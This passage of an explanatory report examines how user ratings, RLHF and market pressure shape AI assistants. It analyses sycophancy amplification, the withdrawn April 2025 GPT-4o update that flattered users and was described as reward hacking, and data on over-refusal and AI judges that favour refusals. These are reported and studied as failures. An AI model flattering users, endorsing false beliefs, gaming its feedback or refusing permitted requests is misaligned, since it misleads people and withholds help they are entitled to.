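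According to the theory, people who feel threatened can protect themselves by keeping their distance from the other person, deciding the activity isn't important, or trying to catch up. The participants who became less willing to work with the winning poker AI may have been keeping their distance, and those who did better after an artificial agent beat them may have been trying to catch up.

The theory also fits the applicant's case. She wants to run a warehouse, not write for a living, so she can probably accept easily that the AI writes a better letter than she does. She might be less comfortable with an AI that plans the stockroom better than she does, because planning is part of the job she wants to be good at. A professional writer could be bothered by the better letter but not by the better stockroom plan.

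However, it is unclear whether an AI can be close to someone in the way the theory requires. Few people feel humiliated because a forklift can lift more than they can. Reich and Teeny argue that generative AI now resembles people enough to invite comparison, since it writes, talks and seems to think. People may still decide that a machine isn't a relevant comparison. Elite chess players can't expect to win a single game against the best chess program, but they still compete for titles and care about beating one another.

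The poker results don't fit the theory perfectly either, because few people's self-image depends on poker. Perhaps imagining a tournament made the game seem important for a few minutes. A better test would be to ask people how much they care about an activity, then have them lose at it to an AI, a friend and a stranger. If the theory applies to AI, people should mind losing to an AI more when they care about the activity.

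People may also compete less fiercely against machines. Asbach's dissertation cites earlier research in which people made lower bids against computers than against other people. In his own auction experiment, 613 people bid against a human opponent who had no help, help from another person or help from an AI. They were more likely to bid past a sensible limit when the opponent had no help, but whether the helper was a person or an AI made no detectable difference. So people may see an AI opponent as less of a rival, but an AI helper doesn't seem to make the contest feel less personal than a human helper does.

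People like AI partners but dislike losing to AI, perhaps because they care whom its skill is helping. A job applicant benefits from a skilled assistant when it writes her letter, but the same skill hurts her chances when a rival uses it. In most of these experiments the AI was an opponent, was a better-rated colleague or had written someone else's work, so the results may overstate how much people mind a superior AI that is working for them.

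### Working beside a more capable tool

People can feel less in charge even when an AI is working for them. Bownds (2026), who writes a blog about the mind and brain, describes giving spoken instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and watching lines of code run by too fast to read. Bownds felt less in control than expected, as if working next to "a superior intelligence". Bownds was unsettled by directing a system whose workings were only dimly understandable, and doesn't describe losing a contest or worrying about a job.

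Other regular users report the reverse. In research on 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, participants consistently linked their continued use to a feeling of greater agency, which often mattered more to them than their concerns about accuracy. Someone who can suddenly write a program or a formal letter may feel more powerful even though the AI does most of the work. That feeling doesn't show whether they become more capable in the long run.

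Findings about people's sense of control also depend on how researchers measure it. *Working with an online artificial partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) describes two online experiments in which people reported less control when they worked with an artificial partner, but an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose. Bownds's account and the chatbot users' answers are both explicit reports, so they may not fully capture how much people feel they are causing what happens.

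Lee, Yin and Jia (2026) gave 269 people writing tasks suited to their occupations. One group wrote without AI, another copied AI-generated text, and a third wrote a draft first and then used AI to improve it. Those who copied felt less ownership of the result, found the work less meaningful and were less confident that they could do it without AI. Those who drafted first gave answers similar to those of people who had worked alone.

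Copying was more enjoyable and satisfying at first. But when participants went back to writing without AI, these benefits reversed, and their confidence and sense of meaning remained lower. Ratings collected only right after the AI-assisted task would not have shown this. In a follow-up survey of 270 people, Lee and colleagues found similar patterns in real work, including tasks other than writing.

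These findings suggest how people could use an AI that writes better than they do and still feel attached to the work. The applicant could write her own account of running the stockroom, ask the assistant to improve it, and keep only the sentences she could explain to an interviewer. The letter might be a little weaker than one the assistant wrote from scratch, but she would be more likely to feel it was hers.

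Writing the first version by hand becomes harder to justify as the gap in ability grows. If an AI can produce a working program in the time it takes a programmer to plan one, a programmer who writes the first version gives up much of the benefit. The programmer could instead decide what the program should do and check the result. That is also active work, but Lee and colleagues' experiment tested drafting, so it doesn't show whether giving instructions and checking would preserve the same sense of ownership.

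## How users' ratings enter the training of models

A developer who saw only the first ratings from Lee and colleagues' experiment would conclude that people like copying AI-written text, and might train an assistant to encourage copying. Training can also amplify raters' preferences, so that a reply six raters in ten prefer becomes the one almost every user receives.

### From choices to scores

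The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a prompt and two responses. Suppose the prompt is the warehouse applicant's draft letter. One response praises the three years of experience it claims, and the other points out that her CV shows eighteen months. A rater picks one. Developers use thousands of such choices to train a reward model that can score new responses.

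The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the praise, the best-fitting score for the praise is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than the score for the alternative.

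An ordinary reward model gives a response one score for everybody. The gap in score between a response that praises the user and one that doesn't would be the same whether 60 raters in 100 always wanted praise and 40 never did, or all 100 were torn and leaned slightly towards it. An assistant trained on that score can't give the 40 something different unless something in the prompt reveals who is asking.

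### How a small majority grows

Developers then train the assistant to write high-scoring responses. Left unchecked, the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore train it to maximise the average reward minus β times the drift. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far the assistant's new probabilities have moved from its old ones. The ideal solution is:

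new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". A small β makes drift cheap, so the rewards count for more.

Suppose the assistant starts out praising the letter half the time, so the odds of praise are 1 to 1. Training multiplies those odds by exp(0.41/β). With β = 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the assistant praises the letter 60 per cent of the time, which matches how often the raters preferred praise. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant praises the letter about 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the assistant agrees with the user after training in this case and two others.

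| β | 60% of raters prefer agreement, assistant starts at 50% | 60% prefer agreement, assistant starts at 20% | 55% prefer agreement, assistant starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 88% |

With β = 0.1, the 40 per cent of raters who wanted the correction would hardly ever get it. Even an assistant that usually corrected people before this training would end up nearly always agreeing with them. But values of β from different companies aren't comparable, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

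The example has only two responses, which differ only in whether they agree with the user. Real responses also differ in accuracy, length and much else. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in general, training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when exp(reward/β) is higher on average among the agreeing replies the original assistant would write than among its corrections.

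This condition can hold even when corrections have the higher average score. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95 per cent of agreeing replies score 0.5 and the other 5 per cent, which are unusually charming, score 3. The agreeing replies average only 0.63. If the assistant starts out agreeing 50 per cent of the time, agreement falls slightly to 49 per cent with β = 1, but rises to 75 per cent with β = 0.5, because the smaller β gives the few charming replies much more weight. A developer who checked only the average scores would not expect this increase.

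Training has less agreement to amplify if the assistant rarely agrees with false claims at the start. With raters split 60 to 40 and β = 0.1, an assistant that agreed in 1 of every 1,000 replies before training would agree in about 5 per cent afterwards.

Shapira and colleagues also tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the assistant's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

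The researchers then used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on prompts where the average scores favoured it and reduced agreement on the others. Optimising harder for human ratings can therefore make an assistant more truthful on questions where the ratings favour the truth.

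Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example with the applicant's letter, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference exactly. The developer would need to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, even though it is often only implied. The team derived the smallest penalty that works in theory but did not train a model with it.

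### Whether raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, were the first to examine closely whether developers' training data favour responses that agree with the user. They drew 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset of human choices and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful, polite or in line with the user's beliefs. A statistical model based on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices for 71.3 per cent of pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

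No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, all else being equal. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, though not always the strongest. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, a win rate of 56 per cent would be enough to turn an even split into 92 per cent agreement. The raters also favoured truthful responses, so their ratings encourage both truth and agreement, even when the two conflict.

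To see which influence is stronger, the team wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space. They scored three kinds of reply with the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the mistake above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. But the bare corrections were replies like "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", and the endorsements were the best of 4,096 attempts, so the result probably reflects the effort put into the replies as much as their agreement with the user. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

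Similarly, human raters tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They didn't hold the misconceptions, so they had no pride at stake, and they couldn't look anything up. Those who chose wrongly were probably fooled, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix such errors.

Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Anthropic trained Claude 2, the model became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to select among another model's replies, some kinds of sycophancy fell. They would have fallen further with a reward model that the team had prompted to value truth. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage of training, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

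Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer reward models, which usually score corrections higher but fail to do so in 30 to 40 per cent of cases. They suspect that the bias against corrections is strongest when people rate responses to their own prompts, because people who hold a mistaken belief will favour replies that share it. They haven't tested this, but if true, it would make ratings from ordinary users riskier than ratings from hired strangers.

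*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a problem with hired raters too. Developers often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether raters agree. If shared working conditions bias all the raters in the same way, they will still agree, and the check will miss the bias. It would also miss a shared liking for agreeable replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too eager to please. The company's own reports show how user ratings can disrupt a system despite its other safeguards.

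OpenAI began rolling out the updated model on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

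The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people give to replies in ChatGPT. OpenAI already combined many signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

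The training formula shows how a change of weights could do this. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 points above agreement, the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.41 points above corrections, β is 0.1, and the assistant starts at 50 per cent agreement. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the assistant ends up agreeing about 2 per cent of the time. It agrees 39 per cent of the time with equal weights, and 61 per cent if the thumbs signal has 60 per cent of the weight. A signal that is harmless at a low weight can therefore change an assistant's behaviour when its weight increases.

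OpenAI's pre-launch test results were mostly good. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

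The A/B tests were a weak check because they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful. The expert testers used a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would bring training closer to people's reflective preferences, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the reports how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

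Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the episode as reward hacking, in which a model exploits its feedback instead of doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI writes only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from them.

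### When AI models do the rating

Developers can avoid some human biases by having an AI model judge the responses. Anthropic did this in part for Claude 2, training its reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. AI judges cost less than people and usually agree with them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

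AI judges penalise ethical refusals less than users do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Chatbot Arena comparisons in which users had penalised refusals. Ethical refusals won 31 per cent of comparisons when GPT-4o judged them and 27 per cent when Llama did, against 8 per cent with users.

The AI judges declared far fewer ties than users did, which raises the win rates from their verdicts for every kind of response. The table therefore leaves out ties and shows wins as a share of wins and losses, calculated from Pasch's figures.

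| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical disclaimer | 43% | 47% | 45% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The AI judges and the users still differ widely on ethical refusals but nearly agree about everything else. Unlike users, both judges penalised technical refusals more than ethical ones. Pasch suggests that safety training taught the judges to treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behaviour. That is plausible, but the study didn't examine the judges' training.

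A high rate of overall agreement can hide this difference. At most 5.3 per cent of the comparisons contained an ethical refusal, so a judge could disagree with users on every such comparison and still agree with them more than 80 per cent of the time.

If developers train an assistant on AI judges' ratings, it will learn to refuse more readily than users would like. Pasch warns of a feedback loop in which AI judges reward refusals during training and again in evaluation. The effect may be weaker, because the AI judges still chose against ethical refusals more often than for them. By the Bradley–Terry formula, refusals scored about 1.85 points below competing responses with users and 0.48 points below with GPT-4o. Training on GPT-4o's ratings would therefore still discourage refusals on average, but less strongly than training on users' ratings. It could encourage refusals on some prompts,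 and the averages don't show how many of those prompts are harmless.

The users also aren't obviously right. Someone who votes against a refusal has no reason to consider the people whom the answer might harm, while an AI judge with safety training may give those people some weight. But AI judges have flaws too. For example, several reward models gave low scores to partial compliance. Both judges in Pasch's study are also old, and newer ones may treat refusals differently.

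### Written rules

Companies also write rules for how their models should behave, partly so that they don't have to accept whatever the ratings reward. OpenAI lists agreement with its Model Spec among the things it considers when choosing reward signals. A written rule can therefore become another score in training, which may conflict with the score for what users like.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models "don't be sycophantic" (quoted by Georgetown Law) and asks them to "politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles. In the much longer version from early 2025, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, OpenAI tells models to be a firm sounding board instead of giving praise, and to engage with sensitive topics rather than default to extreme caution. These rules discourage both flattery, which users tend to reward, and needless refusals,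 which they punish.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A user who prefers blunter feedback can ask for it, and a company can give its chatbot a particular manner.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar position. It tells the model to avoid flattery and to be honest even when honesty is unwelcome, and it treats unnecessary refusals as harmful rather than safe. It relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules. Its test for whether reliance on the model is acceptable is whether users would endorse that reliance on reflection, not how they rate the model in the moment.

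Microsoft's draft code puts more emphasis on obedience. The company published it on 14 September 2026 for its in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft is meant to keep humans in control of very advanced AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

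That last rule would sometimes leave users with unfinished work, which they are unlikely to give a thumbs up. If Microsoft also trained its models on user ratings, that training would reward breaking the code whenever a shortcut pleased users, so the code would need enough weight in training to override the ratings.

### What the rules have changed

The GPT-4o episode shows that a written rule isn't enough to prevent sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it when OpenAI released the update, but no launch test measured whether the model complied.

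OpenAI has since published a broader test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. For each conversation, GPT-5 Thinking grades a model's reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that followed the Model Spec |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
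| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally do better than GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI has become better at training models to follow its rules. Some of the improvement arises because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models, so they were not trained on the current version. The model with the top score also did the grading, and it may favour replies like its own. Its 2-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is small enough to be due to chance.

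The test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, so it measures adherence to any single rule only roughly, and Guo and Wolfe report no separate score for sycophancy. The conversations are also simple and everyday, with no attempt to trick the model or wear it down. Sycophancy often appears when a user keeps insisting, so a model could pass nearly all of these conversations and still give way in a long argument.

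The evidence on refusals is better, because one of OpenAI's tests of safe completions compared models that differed only in their safety training. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparable test of the rule on flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that the rules have not removed the tendency to agree, since even leading models from September 2026 still favoured the user's leaning.

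Microsoft's code can't have had any such effect yet. The company had not used the draft in training when it released the document for consultation, and it plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

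## Which systems people adopt and what companies change to keep them

Users' ratings influence how a company trains its assistant, but the company also needs people to keep using it. A user can vote against a refusal with one click, while switching assistants means giving up saved conversations and familiar habits, perhaps for a rival that refuses just as often. The preferences people show when rating single responses may therefore matter less when they choose a product.

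### What refusals do to market shares

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) tried to draw conclusions about products from votes on responses in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They compared proprietary models, which their companies control, with open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The proprietary models gave better responses but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts.

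The researchers use a discrete choice model, which gives each option a score that adds up what people like and dislike about it. A random element covers what the researchers can't observe, such as a user's mood. They adjust the weight of each quality until the model's predictions match people's actual choices as closely as possible. They can then change one quality, such as how often an assistant refuses, and recalculate the market shares.

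Suppose a proprietary model's answers score 1 point and an open model's score 0, and each refusal lowers the score by 3 points. Neither model refuses ordinary prompts, and by the Bradley–Terry formula 73 per cent of users choose the proprietary one. On risky prompts, the proprietary model refuses 40 per cent of the time and the open model 10 per cent. After deducting the average penalty for refusals, the proprietary model scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the open model −0.3, so the proprietary model's share falls to 52 per cent. If a regulator made both models refuse 40 per cent of risky prompts, the gap would return to 1 point and the proprietary model's share to 73 per cent. The same would happen if both refused 10 per cent.

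These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that a uniform moderation rule could increase market concentration. A rule meant to make AI safer might strengthen the leading companies. Without such a rule, some people will take refused requests to an open model, so one company's strictness may do little to prevent harm.

A simulation like this assumes that people's tastes stay the same and that developers change nothing else. But the developers of open models might respond to a uniform rule by improving their answers. LMArena voters also compare anonymous responses for free, so their votes can't measure how much brands, prices or the effort of switching would matter.

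### Whether users leave after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users sent another message after an assistant refused their first one, which is a closer measure of leaving. Because a language model's output is partly random, the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev used public chat logs to compare conversations that began with near-identical prompts, and obtained precise estimates for 13 samples, each covering one model and one set of conversations.

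In seven of the 13 samples, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Users reacted less strongly than the votes on LMArena might suggest, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would have exaggerated the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the reply. For a model called Koala-13b, the raw gap was 21 points, but it shrank to 3 once Kireyev accounted for the prompts.

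How much a refusal discourages users from continuing also depends on who is asking. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 7.6 percentage points in ordinary traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. Some users kept going because they didn't accept the refusal. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, 78 per cent of the messages that people typed after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

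Kireyev's data come from older models and don't show whether people returned the next day. Someone who gives up on one request may come back an hour later with another, so an abandoned conversation doesn't necessarily mean that the person has stopped using the product.

### Trust and market share

In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants and asked them directly about products (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 2026). The table compares the three assistants that respondents most often used as their main one.

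| Assistant | Used in past month | Main assistant overall | Main assistant for coding | In top three for trust, among non-users who know it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 39% | 54% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 33% | 41% |

Users with experience of both Claude and ChatGPT ranked Claude as more trustworthy by 59 per cent to 41. Claude also ranked above Gemini, by 66 per cent to 34. More than 500 people made each comparison, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

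Trust evidently doesn't guarantee a large market share. One person in five had not heard of Claude, and people may choose an assistant because it is free, familiar or already holds their files. Almost everyone has tried ChatGPT, but people who also use Claude may have sought it out because they were already inclined to trust it, which could explain part of their trust. Zou's survey can't separate this initial inclination from trust that grows with use. By one measure, Claude's users are no more trusting of it than ChatGPT's users are of ChatGPT. About 76 per cent of Claude's users put it in their top three, compared with about 78 per cent of ChatGPT's users for ChatGPT.

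The ranking also doesn't show that people reward an assistant for correcting or refusing them. Much of the survey was about privacy, so respondents may have been thinking of how a company handles their data. *RefusalBench* found that Anthropic's models stand out for refusing biology research prompts, with no such pattern by company among the other models. But few people ask about biology research, and most of those who trust Claude have probably never seen these refusals.

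Market shares are an even weaker guide to demand for correction, because people have hardly any products to choose from that correct their users. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's side. People can still divide their tasks between products, for example by confiding in one assistant and having another check their work. About 43 per cent of Zou's respondents had different main assistants for different kinds of task.

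Zou also asked people why they chose not to use AI for particular tasks. For creative work, the main reason was that they preferred to do it themselves, so a more capable assistant would not necessarily persuade them to use one.

### How much capability and tone are worth

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, applied a discrete choice model to LMArena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. Each response's score depended on the benchmark results of the LLM that wrote it and on the response's tone, readability, length and formatting.

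Voters preferred models with better test results. They disliked a negative tone, as in "this is a terrible idea", about as much as a 10-point drop on a 100-point index of capability. They disliked tentative replies, including "I don't know", about as much as a 6-point drop. This fits the evidence that people dislike harsh criticism and abstentions, but Caoui did not assess whether the criticism or doubt was justified.

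Caoui then estimated consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. To separate the causes of its growth between July 2024 and July 2025, Caoui recalculated the surplus with the newer models' capabilities but the average tone, length and formatting of 2024. The remaining gain was due to capability. The table shows this gain as a share of the total growth, for people who pick the best model for each prompt and for people who stay with one company.

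| Task | Best model for each prompt | One company for everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 71% | 68% |
| Mathematics | 68% | 66% |
| Writing | 65% | 62% |
| Finding information | 60% | 57% |
| Casual conversation | 57% | 54% |
| Practical guidance | 56% | 53% |
| All tasks | 61% | 58% |

Capability accounted for most of the gain in every task, but style accounted for nearly half of it in practical guidance. Capability's true share may be higher, because Caoui counted length as style, and an answer may be longer because it is more complete.

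The estimates of the total gain are less reliable. Caoui estimates a gain of 38 per cent for people who switch between models and 54 per cent for people who stay with one company, or roughly $37 and $53 a month. On the scale used in Caoui's model, the two gains are almost the same, at 1.75 and 1.83 points. The percentages differ mainly because people who stay with one company start from a lower level. The dollar amounts come from applying these percentages to a separate survey's estimate that users got $98 of value a month in 2024.

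People disagreed more about tone than about capability. The average voter slightly preferred a positive tone to a neutral one, but Caoui's figures imply that about 45 per cent of users would prefer the neutral tone on a typical prompt. A company can please almost everyone by making its model more capable, but any single tone it chooses will put off many users.

Companies can also tune a model to the tastes of LMArena's voters. A version of Meta's Maverick model without this tuning did much worse on the site, according to The Decoder.

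### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Subscribers could then choose GPT-4o again. GPT-5 was more capable, so these users must have valued something else.

OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that style as complacent and people-pleasing.

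Users may have protested for reasons other than wanting flattery. OpenAI had already withdrawn an especially flattering update to GPT-4o that April, and people can enjoy a warm tone without wanting an assistant to agree with them. Some had built routines around the model and lost it suddenly. The protests also don't show how many users shared the protesters' view, since those who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to complain.

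OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day. This figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers, who had to select it in place of the default. Caoui cites a newspaper report that about 5 per cent of ChatGPT users were subscribers. If that is right, roughly 2 per cent of subscribers still chose GPT-4o each day.

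ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, so even 0.1 per cent of them would be 800,000 people. The number choosing GPT-4o on any one day would have been lower, because not everyone uses ChatGPT daily. Some GPT-4o users tried to build their own versions before the model disappeared, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

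Other models have inspired similar loyalty. Caoui quotes Anthropic as saying that some users find particular Claude models especially compelling even when newer ones are more capable. But companies now replace models so often that users have little time to get attached. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was partly a response to complaints about losing GPT-4o, and the company retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

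### Personality settings and fewer refusals

OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a base style, such as "Friendly", and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This seems better than looking for one tone to suit everybody, given how much tastes differ.

However, a tone setting may also affect what the assistant says. When Isley and colleagues asked a model to be more considerate, it became more likely to take the user's side in a quarrel. A user who chooses a warmer tone might therefore get fewer corrections without asking for that. The applicant might want a friendlier assistant and still want to know that her dates are wrong.

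OpenAI made these changes under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Also in October, OpenAI added stricter safeguards and brought back a warmer tone, The Decoder reports.

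In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo. He asked for a faster, more reliable and more personalised ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Associated Press (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025) reports that he also wanted ChatGPT to "answer a wider range of questions", which could mean fewer refusals, greater ability or both. OpenAI was more explicit in January 2026, when it promised to address unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses".

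So the company changed both tone and refusals in the direction users' ratings favour, but these reports don't show whether the changes kept people from leaving. Daily use is also a poor measure of how well an assistant corrects people, since someone who learns from a correction may not need to come back with the same problem.

### Buyers who are not the users

Employers and schools often choose the assistant their staff and students use. In Zou's survey, 20 per cent of Microsoft Copilot users had a plan paid for by an employer or school, compared with 7 per cent of ChatGPT users. Although 35 per cent of respondents had used Copilot in the past month, only 4 per cent made it their main assistant, which suggests that an employer can get people to use a product without getting them to prefer it.

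Companies also rank differently among business customers. Brookings cites an analysis by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that put Anthropic's share of the business market at 40 per cent at the end of 2025, OpenAI's at 27 per cent and Google's at 21 per cent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and a share of business spending isn't directly comparable with Claude's 7 per cent share of users in Zou's survey. Even so, the difference in ranking suggests that businesses have other priorities, perhaps including coding, for which many individuals already choose Claude.

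Buyers have good reason to value correction more than users do. If the applicant gets the warehouse job and miscounts the stock, the company loses money, while she has to put up with an assistant that points out her mistake. The company might also welcome an assistant that refuses to add a false forklift licence to a staff record.

But not every buyer wants more refusals. A school may want an assistant that avoids sexual content, while a security firm needs one that will discuss how attacks work. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that companies consistently moderate their chat websites more strictly than the interfaces they offer developers. This may be because developers can add safeguards suited to their own customers, whereas a consumer app has to serve almost anyone.

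Institutions can also decide which model their members use. They can turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt to a new one, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. No published survey seems to have asked buyers and users in the same organisation how readily an assistant should correct people or refuse their requests, so it is unclear how often they disagree.

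### Lawsuits as a counter-pressure

Changes that please most users can harm a few. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT riskier for some people while trying to make it appeal to more. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. Among 800 million weekly users that would be 560,000 people, although the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. Harm to such a small share of users would barely change the average in a satisfaction test.

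Lawsuits can make rare harms expensive for a company even when those harms hardly affect its ratings. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The article also reports that OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

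According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege in their complaints that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. These allegations, which are not court findings, describe failures to correct, abstain and refuse. If courts hold companies responsible for such failures, an assistant that agrees too readily will become a financial risk, even if its users like it.

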